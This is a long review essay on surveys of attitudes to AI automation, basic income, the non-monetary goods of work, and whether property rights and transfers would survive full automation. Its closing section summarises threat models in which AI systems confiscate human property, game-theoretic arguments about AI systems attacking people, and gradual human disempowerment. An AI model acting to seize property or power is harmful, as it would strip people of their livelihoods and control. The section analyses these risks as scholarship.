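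Support for a guaranteed income also falls when people are asked to pay for it. In an older Gallup poll, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI and 52% opposed it. Only 46% of the supporters, or about 22% of all respondents, would pay higher personal taxes to fund it.

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, criticizes Blue Rose's polling in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Blue Rose also tests how much political advertisements raise support for Democrats, and its slides include the script of one that says AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The paper objects that this number has no credible basis. That objection is fair, though the advertisement tests are separate from the jobs question. The paper also complains that the slides bury the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. This complaint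 is weaker, because another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic, and quoting either result alone would mislead.

The same slides contain an odder sign of how much wording matters. Of the respondents, 56% worried that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% worried that they or a family member would lose a job at all. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to have added some worry.

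Open questions can build in assumptions even though they don't offer a fixed list of answers. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered US voters in April 2026. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote an answer to what people should do "to earn a living and feel like they have a purpose" if AI keeps doing more of the work. The most common theme was work that needs human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. Republicans mentioned skilled trades about twice as often as Democrats did, and Democrats mentioned a basic income about seven times as often as Republicans did. The question implies that people will still have to earn a living, so most answers name jobs that the respondent thinks AI cannot do. One electrician looked further ahead and guessed that his own job was safe for 10 to 20 years.

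### Why people would take the money and still prefer jobs

Some people probably would take the salary and also prefer a society with jobs. If the same people had answered Jacobs's question and the Collective Intelligence Project's, at least 27% would have given both answers, since 75% and 52% add up to 127%. The samples were different, so the exact number means little.

The amount of money offered explains part of this. Jacobs offered people most or all of their own salary, Blue Rose offered enough for basic needs, and the Collective Intelligence Project specified no amount. In Jacobs's survey, fewer than half of workers would leave for 70% of their salary. So someone who earns $60,000 could quit for $60,000 but prefer a good job to $20,000 without contradiction, even if they don't love working.

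People may also doubt that the payments would last. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge and took no part in the poll, told Perrigo that people trust their ability to get ahead through work more than they trust the AI economy to give them a stable income. Some of the poll's other results support this. 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund that would share out AI wealth. But people who don't trust a government to pay them have little reason to trust it to employ them. Distrust is therefore a reason to reject both options, though a somewhat stronger one for rejecting the income, because a worker whose employer breaks a promise still has skills to sell. These surveys measure people's expectations, not whether such payments would last. The reasons that the Collective Intelligence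 Project quotes from people who chose jobs are mostly about purpose, company and idleness, with little about missed payments.

Both sides often mentioned meaning in those reasons, but they disagreed about whether a meaningful life requires a job. Among participants, 59% agreed with a respondent who wrote that "meaningful work gives people purpose, stability, and social connection", and 62% agreed with one who chose the income and wrote that people could do meaningful things without having to work to survive.

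The project asked respondents what makes a job good and then whether their own job met that standard. Only 26.6% said it did, although 66.8% thought their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. Someone can therefore want to leave their current job and also want a society full of good jobs, especially when the question describes those jobs as having shorter hours and better conditions.

Many people also worry about what others would do with free time. One respondent feared that with a guaranteed income many people would only drink, take drugs, eat and sleep. Agreement with this ranged from 19% among Buddhist participants to 79% among those aged 56 to 65, though both groups must be small in a sample of about 1,000, so these percentages are rough. A person who holds this view might happily accept a salary for life but dread the same offer being made to the neighbours. People can also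 worry more about others out of sympathy. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% worried that young people would find fewer opportunities because of AI, while 56% worried about their own family.

The value of being free to quit also depends on whether other people keep working. A person who quits alone can open a shop, return to an employer later or hear about work from friends who still have jobs. Nearly half of Jacobs's workers had plans of this sort, either to look for paid work or to start a business. If everyone stopped working because machines did everything, most of those plans would fail. A person can therefore want to quit and hope that others keep working without being a hypocrite, just as someone can skip an election and still want the country to hold them.

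The size of the payment and the presence of other workers seem to me the strongest explanations, because they follow from the offers themselves and don't require guessing about anyone's psychology. Fear that payments would stop has the least direct support. To separate the explanations properly, a researcher would have to offer the same people the same guaranteed income and vary only whether everyone else stops working too.

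### Tasks, occupations and one's own job

People are more open to automation when they are asked about tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), researchers asked US workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations, and prompted them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment before answering. The workers still favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, meaning that their average rating was above 3. When asked an open question about how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, 28.0% of the workers voiced fears or other negative feelings. Each task counts equally in the 46.1%, whether it takes five minutes a week or fills the day, so the figure does not mean that workers want to hand over that share of their working time.

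Wanting to lose some tasks is also different from wanting to lose the role. If a nurse spends a third of each shift on paperwork and a machine takes it over, the nurse has more time for patients. If machines also take over patient care, the job is gone. Workers can also misjudge which tasks they can lose without harm, because dull tasks sometimes require expertise. The inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's comparison lost the expert part of their work, and their wages fell.

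People are much less keen on automation when the question is about their whole job. In the Collective Intelligence Project's poll, 40% of respondents expected their own job to be automated within ten years, but only 21% thought it should happen.

People seem more relaxed about AI taking other people's jobs than their own. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, once for AI as it was at the time and once for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations that participants supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

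Their October 2025 working paper draws on 23,570 ratings, according to the abstract reprinted by the blog marketdesigner (2026) in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* That is about 25 ratings per occupation, enough to show a broad pattern but not to say much about any one job. For 12% of occupations, people rejected automation however good the machine was, because they found it morally repugnant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average repugnance score was 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks. The scores for athletes (5.52) and administrative law judges (5.62) fit the earlier suggestion that customers and citizens would keep paying for human football and human judges.

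The 58% and the 21% are only roughly comparable, so they don't establish that people want to automate everyone's job but their own. The surveys covered different populations, and 58% of occupations may employ far more or far fewer than 58% of workers. The Harvard scenario also specified how well and how cheaply the machine would work, and someone can approve of a machine that files documents well without approving of its effect on the clerks.

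The study bears on Trammell and Imas's debate over how much work customers would reserve for people. If objections on principle protect only about an eighth of occupations, most of the remaining resistance could fade as machines improve. However, the protected occupations might employ a larger share of workers once machines do the rest. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate number of White and female workers, so this resistance would not protect everyone equally.

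A link between trust and delegation appears in private life too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a November 2026 survey covering everyday tasks as well as work, found that participants wanted very different amounts of automation in different areas. Each extra point of trust in an AI agent was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation on a five-point scale. This is a correlation, and 61.9% of the participants, who were recruited through Prolific and the researchers' own networks, already had a positive attitude to AI.

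### Owning machines and not working

In the central scenario, people lose their jobs but own the machines. The closest questions in these surveys are the ones Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reported the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* before the 2026 midterm elections and argued that policymakers should spend more time working out how a jobs guarantee could function.

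When Blue Rose asked who should own the robots and AI systems, the most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. An even larger percentage wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But few respondents liked the idea of a life without work. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to see the freedom to pursue one's own interests as a good thing, but fewer than 30% in either group did. Respondents also preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, although people who voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards the basic income than others did.

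In Ramamurti's account, the poll covered ownership and idleness in separate questions, so it does not show how people who want an equal share of the robots would feel about living on that share. Income from one's own property might feel more dignified than a government payment, as it seems to for many retired people with savings. Or it might make no difference, if what people dread is that nobody will need them. None of the surveys in this section includes a question about whether people would want to live in a world where they securely own everything and do no work.

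When the Collective Intelligence Project asked why people should get a share of AI's wealth, 46% said that AI draws on knowledge humanity built up together, 32% wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13% thought people should be paid because AI companies trained on their data. The most popular reason implies that the wealth is a common inheritance, so people have a claim to it whether or not they ever lost a job, and such a claim is much closer to ownership than unemployment benefit is.

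Fewer people seemed to want a say in managing a global AI wealth fund. 52% preferred that a small expert team run it at the start, and 69% preferred a large representative council once the fund was worldwide. 48% wanted members to be chosen mainly for their expertise, 34% wanted elections, and 11% wanted governments to appoint them. Respondents also gave differing answers about how the money should reach them. As a response to automation in their own community, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. For the global fund, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them.

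### Democracy and the feeling of control

Losing their role as workers could change how people see their role as voters. In *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analyse survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology.

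They ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States to test whether the belief causes the dissatisfaction. Some participants saw a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others saw one in which it creates jobs. Those who saw the replacement scenario reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future. The experiments show that the description of AI made a difference, but both descriptions were slanted, so the positive one may have raised trust as much as the negative one lowered it. According to the University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, the study did not examine the psychological mechanism.

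Beliefs like these can spread before many jobs disappear. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. If they were right on average, one in five would lose their job. Job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the technology, although the payroll data on young workers described earlier suggest the effect may not be zero.

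In Jacobs's survey, workers who thought that AI would replace their own job were, if anything, less gloomy about its effect on their country's politics, while workers who expected it to harm jobs throughout their industry were gloomier. Expecting to be replaced also had no clear link with planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. One reading is that people can put up with losing a job if they expect to find another. Among workers who cared most about status and expected AI to replace them, 54% thought that it would increase the work available in their industry. Under full automation, workers could not expect to find other jobs.

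People's beliefs about AI also shape the policies they support. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI harms workers and consumers and benefits only firms, while 33.5% thought that it complements workers' skills. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, while the second favoured helping workers adapt. Many of the people most afraid of AI might therefore prefer slowing it down to a government plan to distribute ownership of the machines.

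The discussion so far concerns jobs. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how handing government decisions to AI affects people's sense of control. They analysed the answers of 1,198 UK participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant read about three kinds of government work (taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions) and was randomly assigned one of five versions of each. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, AI did it, with advantages such as greater efficiency. The other three described the same advantages but added a paragraph warning that the state could become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it made them.

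After each text, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". In the human version, 45.4% felt a loss of control, meaning that they scored above the middle of the scale. In the version that warned of dependency, 81.6% did. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people in the human version who wanted more AI in government, which may be a coincidence or a slip. The averages on the seven-point scale show the same rise, from 4.14 to 5.43.)

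The jump to 81.6% mainly shows that participants believed what they read, since they said the country was losing control just after reading that the state was losing its human capacity. The version that described benefits without a warning is better evidence. Compared with the human version, it raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points. People thought the government would serve them better, yet they felt less in charge of it.

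Owners of automated companies could easily feel the same way, content with their dividends but uneasy about who makes the decisions. But the statements in the experiment are about government, and shareholders may not expect a say. Some people may also care more about good decisions than about making them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's poll, 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about AI's impact on their lives, and 28% disagreed. Nearly half of the people who read only about human officials already felt that control was slipping away, so the feeling is not entirely about machines.

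## What work provides besides income

Surveys record what people expect to feel without a job, and those expectations may be wrong. Another approach is to list what jobs provide besides pay and then study how people who already live without jobs fare.

### The goods of work

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog list four things people get from work besides a wage. Excellence means becoming good at something and producing something good. Social contribution means being useful to other people. Community means doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms. Social recognition means having other people's respect.

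A job can provide some of these benefits without the rest. The two philosophers give the example of a lonely gravedigger, who does useful work without company or respect. The young Karl Marx pursued excellence, but he was isolated and unrecognized and could not tell whether his ideas would help anyone. People who make cheap ornaments together may enjoy each other's company and get little else from the job.

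Gheaus and Herzog argue that labour markets can be unjust if they cut people off from goods that money cannot buy and that very many people want as an irreplaceable part of a good life. These goods need not come from employment, but most people have to work for a living and have few hours left to find them elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income or much shorter working hours would weaken this link between the goods and employment.

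Psychologists usually start from Marie Jahoda's list, drawn up around 1980, of five by-products of a job: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Three of these resemble community, contribution and recognition. The other two, structure and activity, are new and matter even to someone with no ambition to excel.

Philosophers disagree about which good matters most. *Recognition, Craft and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'* (Sinnicks and Reeves, 2024) compares a view that puts social esteem for a useful contribution first with one that puts craft first. *Good Work* argues that most people want self-realization at work only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. The disagreement matters under full automation because a woodcarver can keep improving however good the machines are, but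 it is harder to be useful when machines already do everything useful.

### Losing a job

*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies that followed people over time. Unemployment harmed mental health and life satisfaction. The effect on life satisfaction was larger for men than for women, and it grew the longer people were out of work.

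The size of the harm depends on the comparison. In an earlier meta-analysis by Paul and Moser, unemployed people were 0.54 standard deviations more distressed than employed people, but people who moved into unemployment became only 0.19 standard deviations more distressed. Part of the larger gap is probably because distressed people are more likely to be out of work in the first place. Gedikli and colleagues found preliminary evidence that unemployment and mental health affect each other. Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, collected 327 estimates and found a small negative average effect. Finding a job again seems to improve mental health about as much as losing one harms it. In *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, the pooled estimates are that symptoms fall by 0.19 or 0.27 standard deviations, depending on the method, although the reviewers rate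 the evidence as low in certainty.

A small average effect can include some very bad outcomes. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a Danish study of plant closures. Closures help isolate the effect of job loss because the whole workforce loses its jobs at once, regardless of each worker's health. Mortality among the displaced workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, even though Denmark has a generous welfare system.

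Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people rated their lives as a whole lower than employed people did, but the two groups' average mood during the day was about the same. The unemployed felt sadder than the employed during similar activities but spent more of the day on activities they enjoyed.

Jahoda attributed the harm of unemployment mainly to losing the by-products of work, while the psychologist David Fryer blamed the loss of money, which stops people from planning their lives. Creed and Macintyre tested both explanations on unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so the results cannot show what caused what.

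Unemployed people are a poor guide to a society in which machines do everything, because they want a job, live among people who have one, and have usually lost income. In the central scenario, people would keep their income and nobody would have a job.

### Reaching retirement age

The retirement of long-term unemployed people is a cleaner test, because it changes what others expect of them but little else. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used an annual German survey that followed the same people from 1984 to 2009. They compared the life satisfaction, self-rated from 0 to 10, of 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with that of 2,115 people who retired from a job.

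| | Last interview before retiring | First interview after retiring |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

When the unemployed group retired, their days hardly changed and their household income rose by only about 6%. After adjusting for income, health, job search and other differences, Hetschko and colleagues estimate that retiring from unemployment raised satisfaction by about 0.25 points more than retiring from a job. Among people with no earlier long spell of unemployment, the estimate was 0.41 for men and close to zero for women. The coefficients imply that women who had been through such a spell gained about as much as men.

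The researchers attribute this to a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which people stop applying to someone who retires. In a column for VoxEU, they write that life satisfaction returns to its level before the last spell of unemployment, so loss of identity seems to be the major part of the long-term psychological harm. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these numbers, because retirement closed only about a third of the raw gap between the two groups, though much of the rest reflects lower incomes and worse health. Retirement also ends dealings with the employment office, which may be a relief for reasons unrelated to identity.

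Retirees generally do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70%, dipped and recovered for 25%, and improved steadily for 5%. The sample included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which probably makes the results look better than they would for all retirees. Retirement also does harm that satisfaction scores don't measure. Rohwedder and Willis used differences in retirement rules between countries and found that retiring early substantially reduces cognitive ability.

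Like the citizens of a fully automated society, retirees have an income and no duty to work. But retirees also have a career behind them, and many people think they earned their rest by working. A 25-year-old who had never been able to contribute anything would have no such career.

### People with less need to work

Studies of lottery winners are the usual evidence that people value work for more than money. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, though many took unpaid leave or cut their hours. Over their lifetimes, Swedish winners spent about 11% of their winnings on extra leisure.

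These figures seem to clash with Jacobs's finding that about three quarters of workers would quit for a guaranteed income at their full salary, but the offers were very different. Jacobs's workers would receive the money only if they quit, while a lottery winner who stays keeps both the prize and the wage. Many of the prizes were also too small to live on. The average in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, which would pay about $16,000 a year at a 4% return. In one American study, the average prize was $7.2 million, and people who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, but a few jackpots can pull such averages far above the typical prize. The studies therefore show that most people with more money still choose a paid job over no job, but not that they would work for nothing.

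Citizens of the Gulf states had something closer to a guaranteed job. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. But public jobs have also come with more security, higher pay and lighter workloads, so the comparison cannot show whether people benefit from the job itself or from its terms. Under full automation, income from machines could pay for jobs much as oil income could. Citizens would also face a similar risk. After oil prices fell in 2014, some governments cut subsidies and met protests with repression.

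American work relief in the 1930s provides better evidence that state-provided jobs can do lasting good. Aizer and colleagues found that young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which did environmental work, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. But the participants did useful work and went on to ordinary jobs, and full automation would rule out both.

How well financially dependent spouses fare depends heavily on whether they want a job. One study of mothers found that wellbeing depended mostly on whether their situation matched what they wanted. Mothers at home who wanted a job had the lowest wellbeing, lower even than mothers who worked only because they needed the money.

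### What separates those who do well

The groups without paid jobs differ in four respects:

| Group | Chose to be without a job | Others accept it | Secure income | Structured days | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No | No | Often not | Often not | Badly |
| Unemployed people who retire | Often not | Yes | Yes | Little change | Better than before |
| Willing retirees | Yes | Yes | Usually | Up to them | Mostly as well as before |
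| Forced retirees | No | Yes | Varies | Varies | Worse than willing retirees |
| Mothers at home who want a job | No | Often | Depends on a partner | Yes | Badly |

Chan and colleagues put most weight on whether people choose to retire. Willing and forced retirees face the same social expectations, yet willing retirees report better physical and mental health, even in studies that control for differences in health and income. But choice cannot explain everything. German rules obliged many of the unemployed people in the Hetschko study to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and their satisfaction still rose. In a summary of their robustness checks, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the gain was even larger when retirement was outside the person's control. Being excused from work therefore seems to help even people who did not ask for it.

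Security matters as well. In one comparison, job loss from plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work. The evidence that structure matters is weaker. The retiring Germans felt better without a new routine, which suggests a lack of structure was not their main problem.

If nobody worked, the expectation that adults should have a job would probably fade. The British research centre What Works Wellbeing describes a study of 10,702 people in 347 areas over 17 years, in which being unemployed did less harm where local unemployment was high. Chan and colleagues cite similar findings for people whose partners are out of work. But only a minority were unemployed even in the worst-hit areas, so it is a guess that the pattern would hold if nobody worked. The same review notes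 that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high.

Choice is harder to restore, because full automation would leave no ordinary job to choose. People who still wanted one would be in the same position as the unhappy mothers at home. How people fared would therefore depend largely on whether they stopped wanting jobs. The retired Germans in the study had stopped, since Hetschko and colleagues counted only people who said they did not intend to return to work. Someone who grew up in a society without jobs might never want one, so the people alive during the change would have the most to lose.

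### Crediting creative work to a machine

People can lose some of the nonfinancial benefits of work while they still have something to do. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested this with nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign to make people drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a random half that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI marketing software had. Participants rated how meaningful the rating task was, from 1 to 7, before and after doing it. At the end they could suggest a slogan of their own.

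With both countries combined, the AI label lowered the meaning score by 0.09 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations, but neither country's result was statistically significant on its own. The effect is also small compared with that of the task itself, which people found dull. In the Netherlands, the average score fell by 0.47 points even among people who thought a professional had written the slogans.

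The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the Dutch sample, where the drop was over four points. The drop in the United States was under one point and could easily have been due to chance, though so could the difference between the countries.

Participants also trusted the supposed AI author less and rated its slogans slightly lower. If they thought the slogans were worse, they had more reason to offer a better one, yet fewer did. Perhaps they felt that a campaign run with software had no place for their ideas, or perhaps they cared less about it. In an earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, by contrast, people who believed that ChatGPT had written a story typed about 19% more words in a follow-up task than people who believed a person had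 written it. However, only participants who had chosen to continue did that task.

The slogan experiment took a few minutes, offered no pay for extra effort and left the judging to people. It suggests that knowing a machine did the creative part can discourage people a little, but it cannot show how they would feel after years in which machines did the judging too.

### Whether income could replace work

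The argument that income cannot make up for the loss of work has four premises:

1. Jobs provide excellence, contribution, community, recognition and a structure for the day.
2. People's lives go worse without these goods.
3. Money cannot buy them.
4. Without jobs, most people would not find them elsewhere.

If all four are true, no dividend would fully compensate people for full automation.

Jobs provide these goods very unevenly. Chan and colleagues report that retirement slightly lowers people's sense of purpose on average but often raises it for those leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy. For them, an income without the job could be better in every respect, while a surgeon has more to lose.

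The claim that lives go worse without these goods rests mostly on studies of unemployed people, who also face poverty and stigma. There is good evidence that they rate their lives lower than other people do. But their average mood is about the same, so the claim will seem weaker to someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant days than to someone who cares about purpose.

Money seems to be a poor source of meaning. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson shows that life satisfaction rises with income both within and between countries. A sense of purpose does not follow the same pattern. Across 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose, though this difference disappears after accounting for religion. In a Japanese government survey, *ikigai* (roughly, what makes life worth living) rose only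 weakly with income and was much more closely linked to volunteering and community life.

Gheaus and Herzog tie goods such as respect and friendship to paid jobs because earning a living leaves people little time to pursue them elsewhere. But someone with enough money not to need a job could spend forty hours a week on a choir, a garden or a sick parent. So even if money cannot buy respect or friendship, people with money and free time might still be able to get them. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would in fact find these goods outside paid work.

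Studies of volunteering support the optimists. Among older adults, volunteering is associated with higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better health. The benefits appear at one hour a week, far less than a full-time job, and increase little beyond two. But healthier and happier people may be more likely to volunteer, and most of the people studied had already had careers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as a universal basic income would fall well short, because cash does not replace the other benefits of work, remove the stigma of not working or give people a choice. This is convincing if most people keep their jobs, but less so if nobody has one, because the stigma could then disappear. They also leave out trials of basic income because participants generally do not meet their criterion of not working or not needing to work. Those trials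 would not show whether a basic income is enough in a society without jobs, since the participants live among people who have them.

Stevenson describes a closer precedent, in which machines took over much of a role that had given people their identity. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the heavy work of American housewives. At first, standards rose to fill the time, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that their constant activity no longer had a point, which Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Over the following decades, large numbers of women took paid jobs. Full automation would remove that option. Stevenson proposes giving more honour to roles outside the market, such as parent, neighbour, mentor and coach, before people need them to replace paid work.

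These roles could probably supply community, which depends least on employment. Chan and colleagues found that losing a job does not necessarily reduce contact with friends and family, and that unemployed people give up clubs and outings largely because they cannot afford them. Recognition could also survive if people came to admire good neighbours as much as good lawyers. People who want structure can easily arrange it.

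Contribution is the hardest of these goods to replace. A volunteer at a food bank is useful because the food bank is short of workers. If machines could run it better, a volunteer could still provide company to visitors who prefer a person, just as parents and friends would still matter to people who want them in particular. But nobody could be useful in the way a farmer or an engineer is now, by doing something that would otherwise go undone. If *Good Work* is right, this loss would also spoil the other goods, since most people would care less about being skilled if their skill helped no one. Amateur chess suggests otherwise, where players still study openings even though computers have beaten the best players for decades and amateur games are of little use to anyone else.

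## Whether property rights and public transfers would last

Living without a job is comfortable only while income keeps arriving. Under full automation, people who own machines, land or companies would collect income from their property, and everyone else would need public transfers, which are payments or services that a state funds through taxes. The two groups' interests can conflict, because owners are safest when the state finds it hard to take things, while people who live on transfers need a state that can tax owners heavily. So even a guarantee that property would be safe would do little for the poorer half of US households, who hold 2% of the country's wealth.

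A government or a rich elite might stop paying transfers or seize other people's property. AI systems might also seize property if they came to pursue aims of their own.

### The case that people could live this way indefinitely

Many people already live on ownership and transfers, such as retired teachers with pensions and paid-off houses. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, including destitute, disabled and above all elderly people. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing for ever.

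Support for people severely disabled from birth is better evidence than support for elderly people that a state can look after those who bring it no money. Most elderly people paid taxes for decades, they vote, and every worker hopes to be old one day. People severely disabled from birth never paid in. But every country that supports them has an economy in which most adults work, so none has had to decide whether to keep paying when its economy needed nobody's work.

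Transfers could in principle continue even if the recipients had no power at all. Suppose a few rich people own all the machines and pay tax on them. If one of them cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that forces the cheat to pay. Each keeps paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped. But the rich could agree among themselves to stop paying, and Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than the wealthy enforcing taxes on one another.

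In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works for the automation company Mechanize, argues that capable AI systems would be reluctant to take people's property if they held property themselves. He would let such systems earn wages, sign contracts and own land, shares or bonds. People would no longer own AI systems, but they could own almost anything else, such as land or chip companies, and live on the income without working.

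Assadi's main example is Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and divide that property among themselves, and Alaska could not stop them. They don't, because everyone else would realize that they might be next, and people who expect to lose what they have see little reason to work or invest. Assadi also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

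Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work but people in a fully automated economy would not, so AI systems could rob everyone who produces nothing and leave the rest alone. Assadi replied that AI systems would become obsolete too. A weak model might still earn wages but expect stronger models to overtake it. If the stronger models confiscated people's property because people were useless, the weak model could infer that its own savings would be taken later. It might then refuse to work on the old terms, and the stronger models would lose more than they gained.

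This reasoning holds only if there are several kinds of AI system that depend on one another. Assadi told AXRP that a single system able to do everything could take everyone else's property. Filan added that strong systems could replace weak ones with copies of themselves, which would make a general strike less of a threat. He also worried that small risks would add up, and imagined that each system had a 0.5% chance of starting to confiscate property. If 200 systems each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%, and after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi thinks AI systems might police one another to prevent this. He roughly estimates the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

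### Whether trade makes peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but they rely on the gains from trade. They begin with a choice that people and AI systems each make once, with invented payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
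| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts one at a time. If every trade gives each side 3 and they can keep trading until one attacks, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

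The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain now. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would, in general, only raise the number of trades needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. A side that trades every day could therefore discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, while one that trades once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06% a year.

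A side that expects an attack also still does better by attacking, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the two sides would have to coordinate, and they see legal rights as a way to signal peaceful intentions.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases each side had something the other wanted. Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails if human labour loses all value to AI systems. People could still sell land and other resources for a while, but once AI systems had bought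 what they wanted, they would gain more by seizing the rest than by trading for it. In the central scenario machines need no human work, so the argument better explains why people would be safe during the transition than afterwards. Assadi's argument avoids this problem because it does not require people to be useful.

### Institutions that needed people

Pessimists start by asking why institutions treat people as well as they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, people deliberately steer economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments need human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people even when nobody is steering. Many regimes have seized property and committed mass murder, but they still relied on people, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually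 collapsed.

Machines could remove that limit. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The losses could also compound, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money to influence the laws meant to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to afford food or land that AI systems used more profitably, even if property law stayed intact. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

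Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools, roads and courts partly because educated citizens with secure property pay more tax. Parents might still want human teachers after AGI, but the government would no longer earn anything by funding a school.

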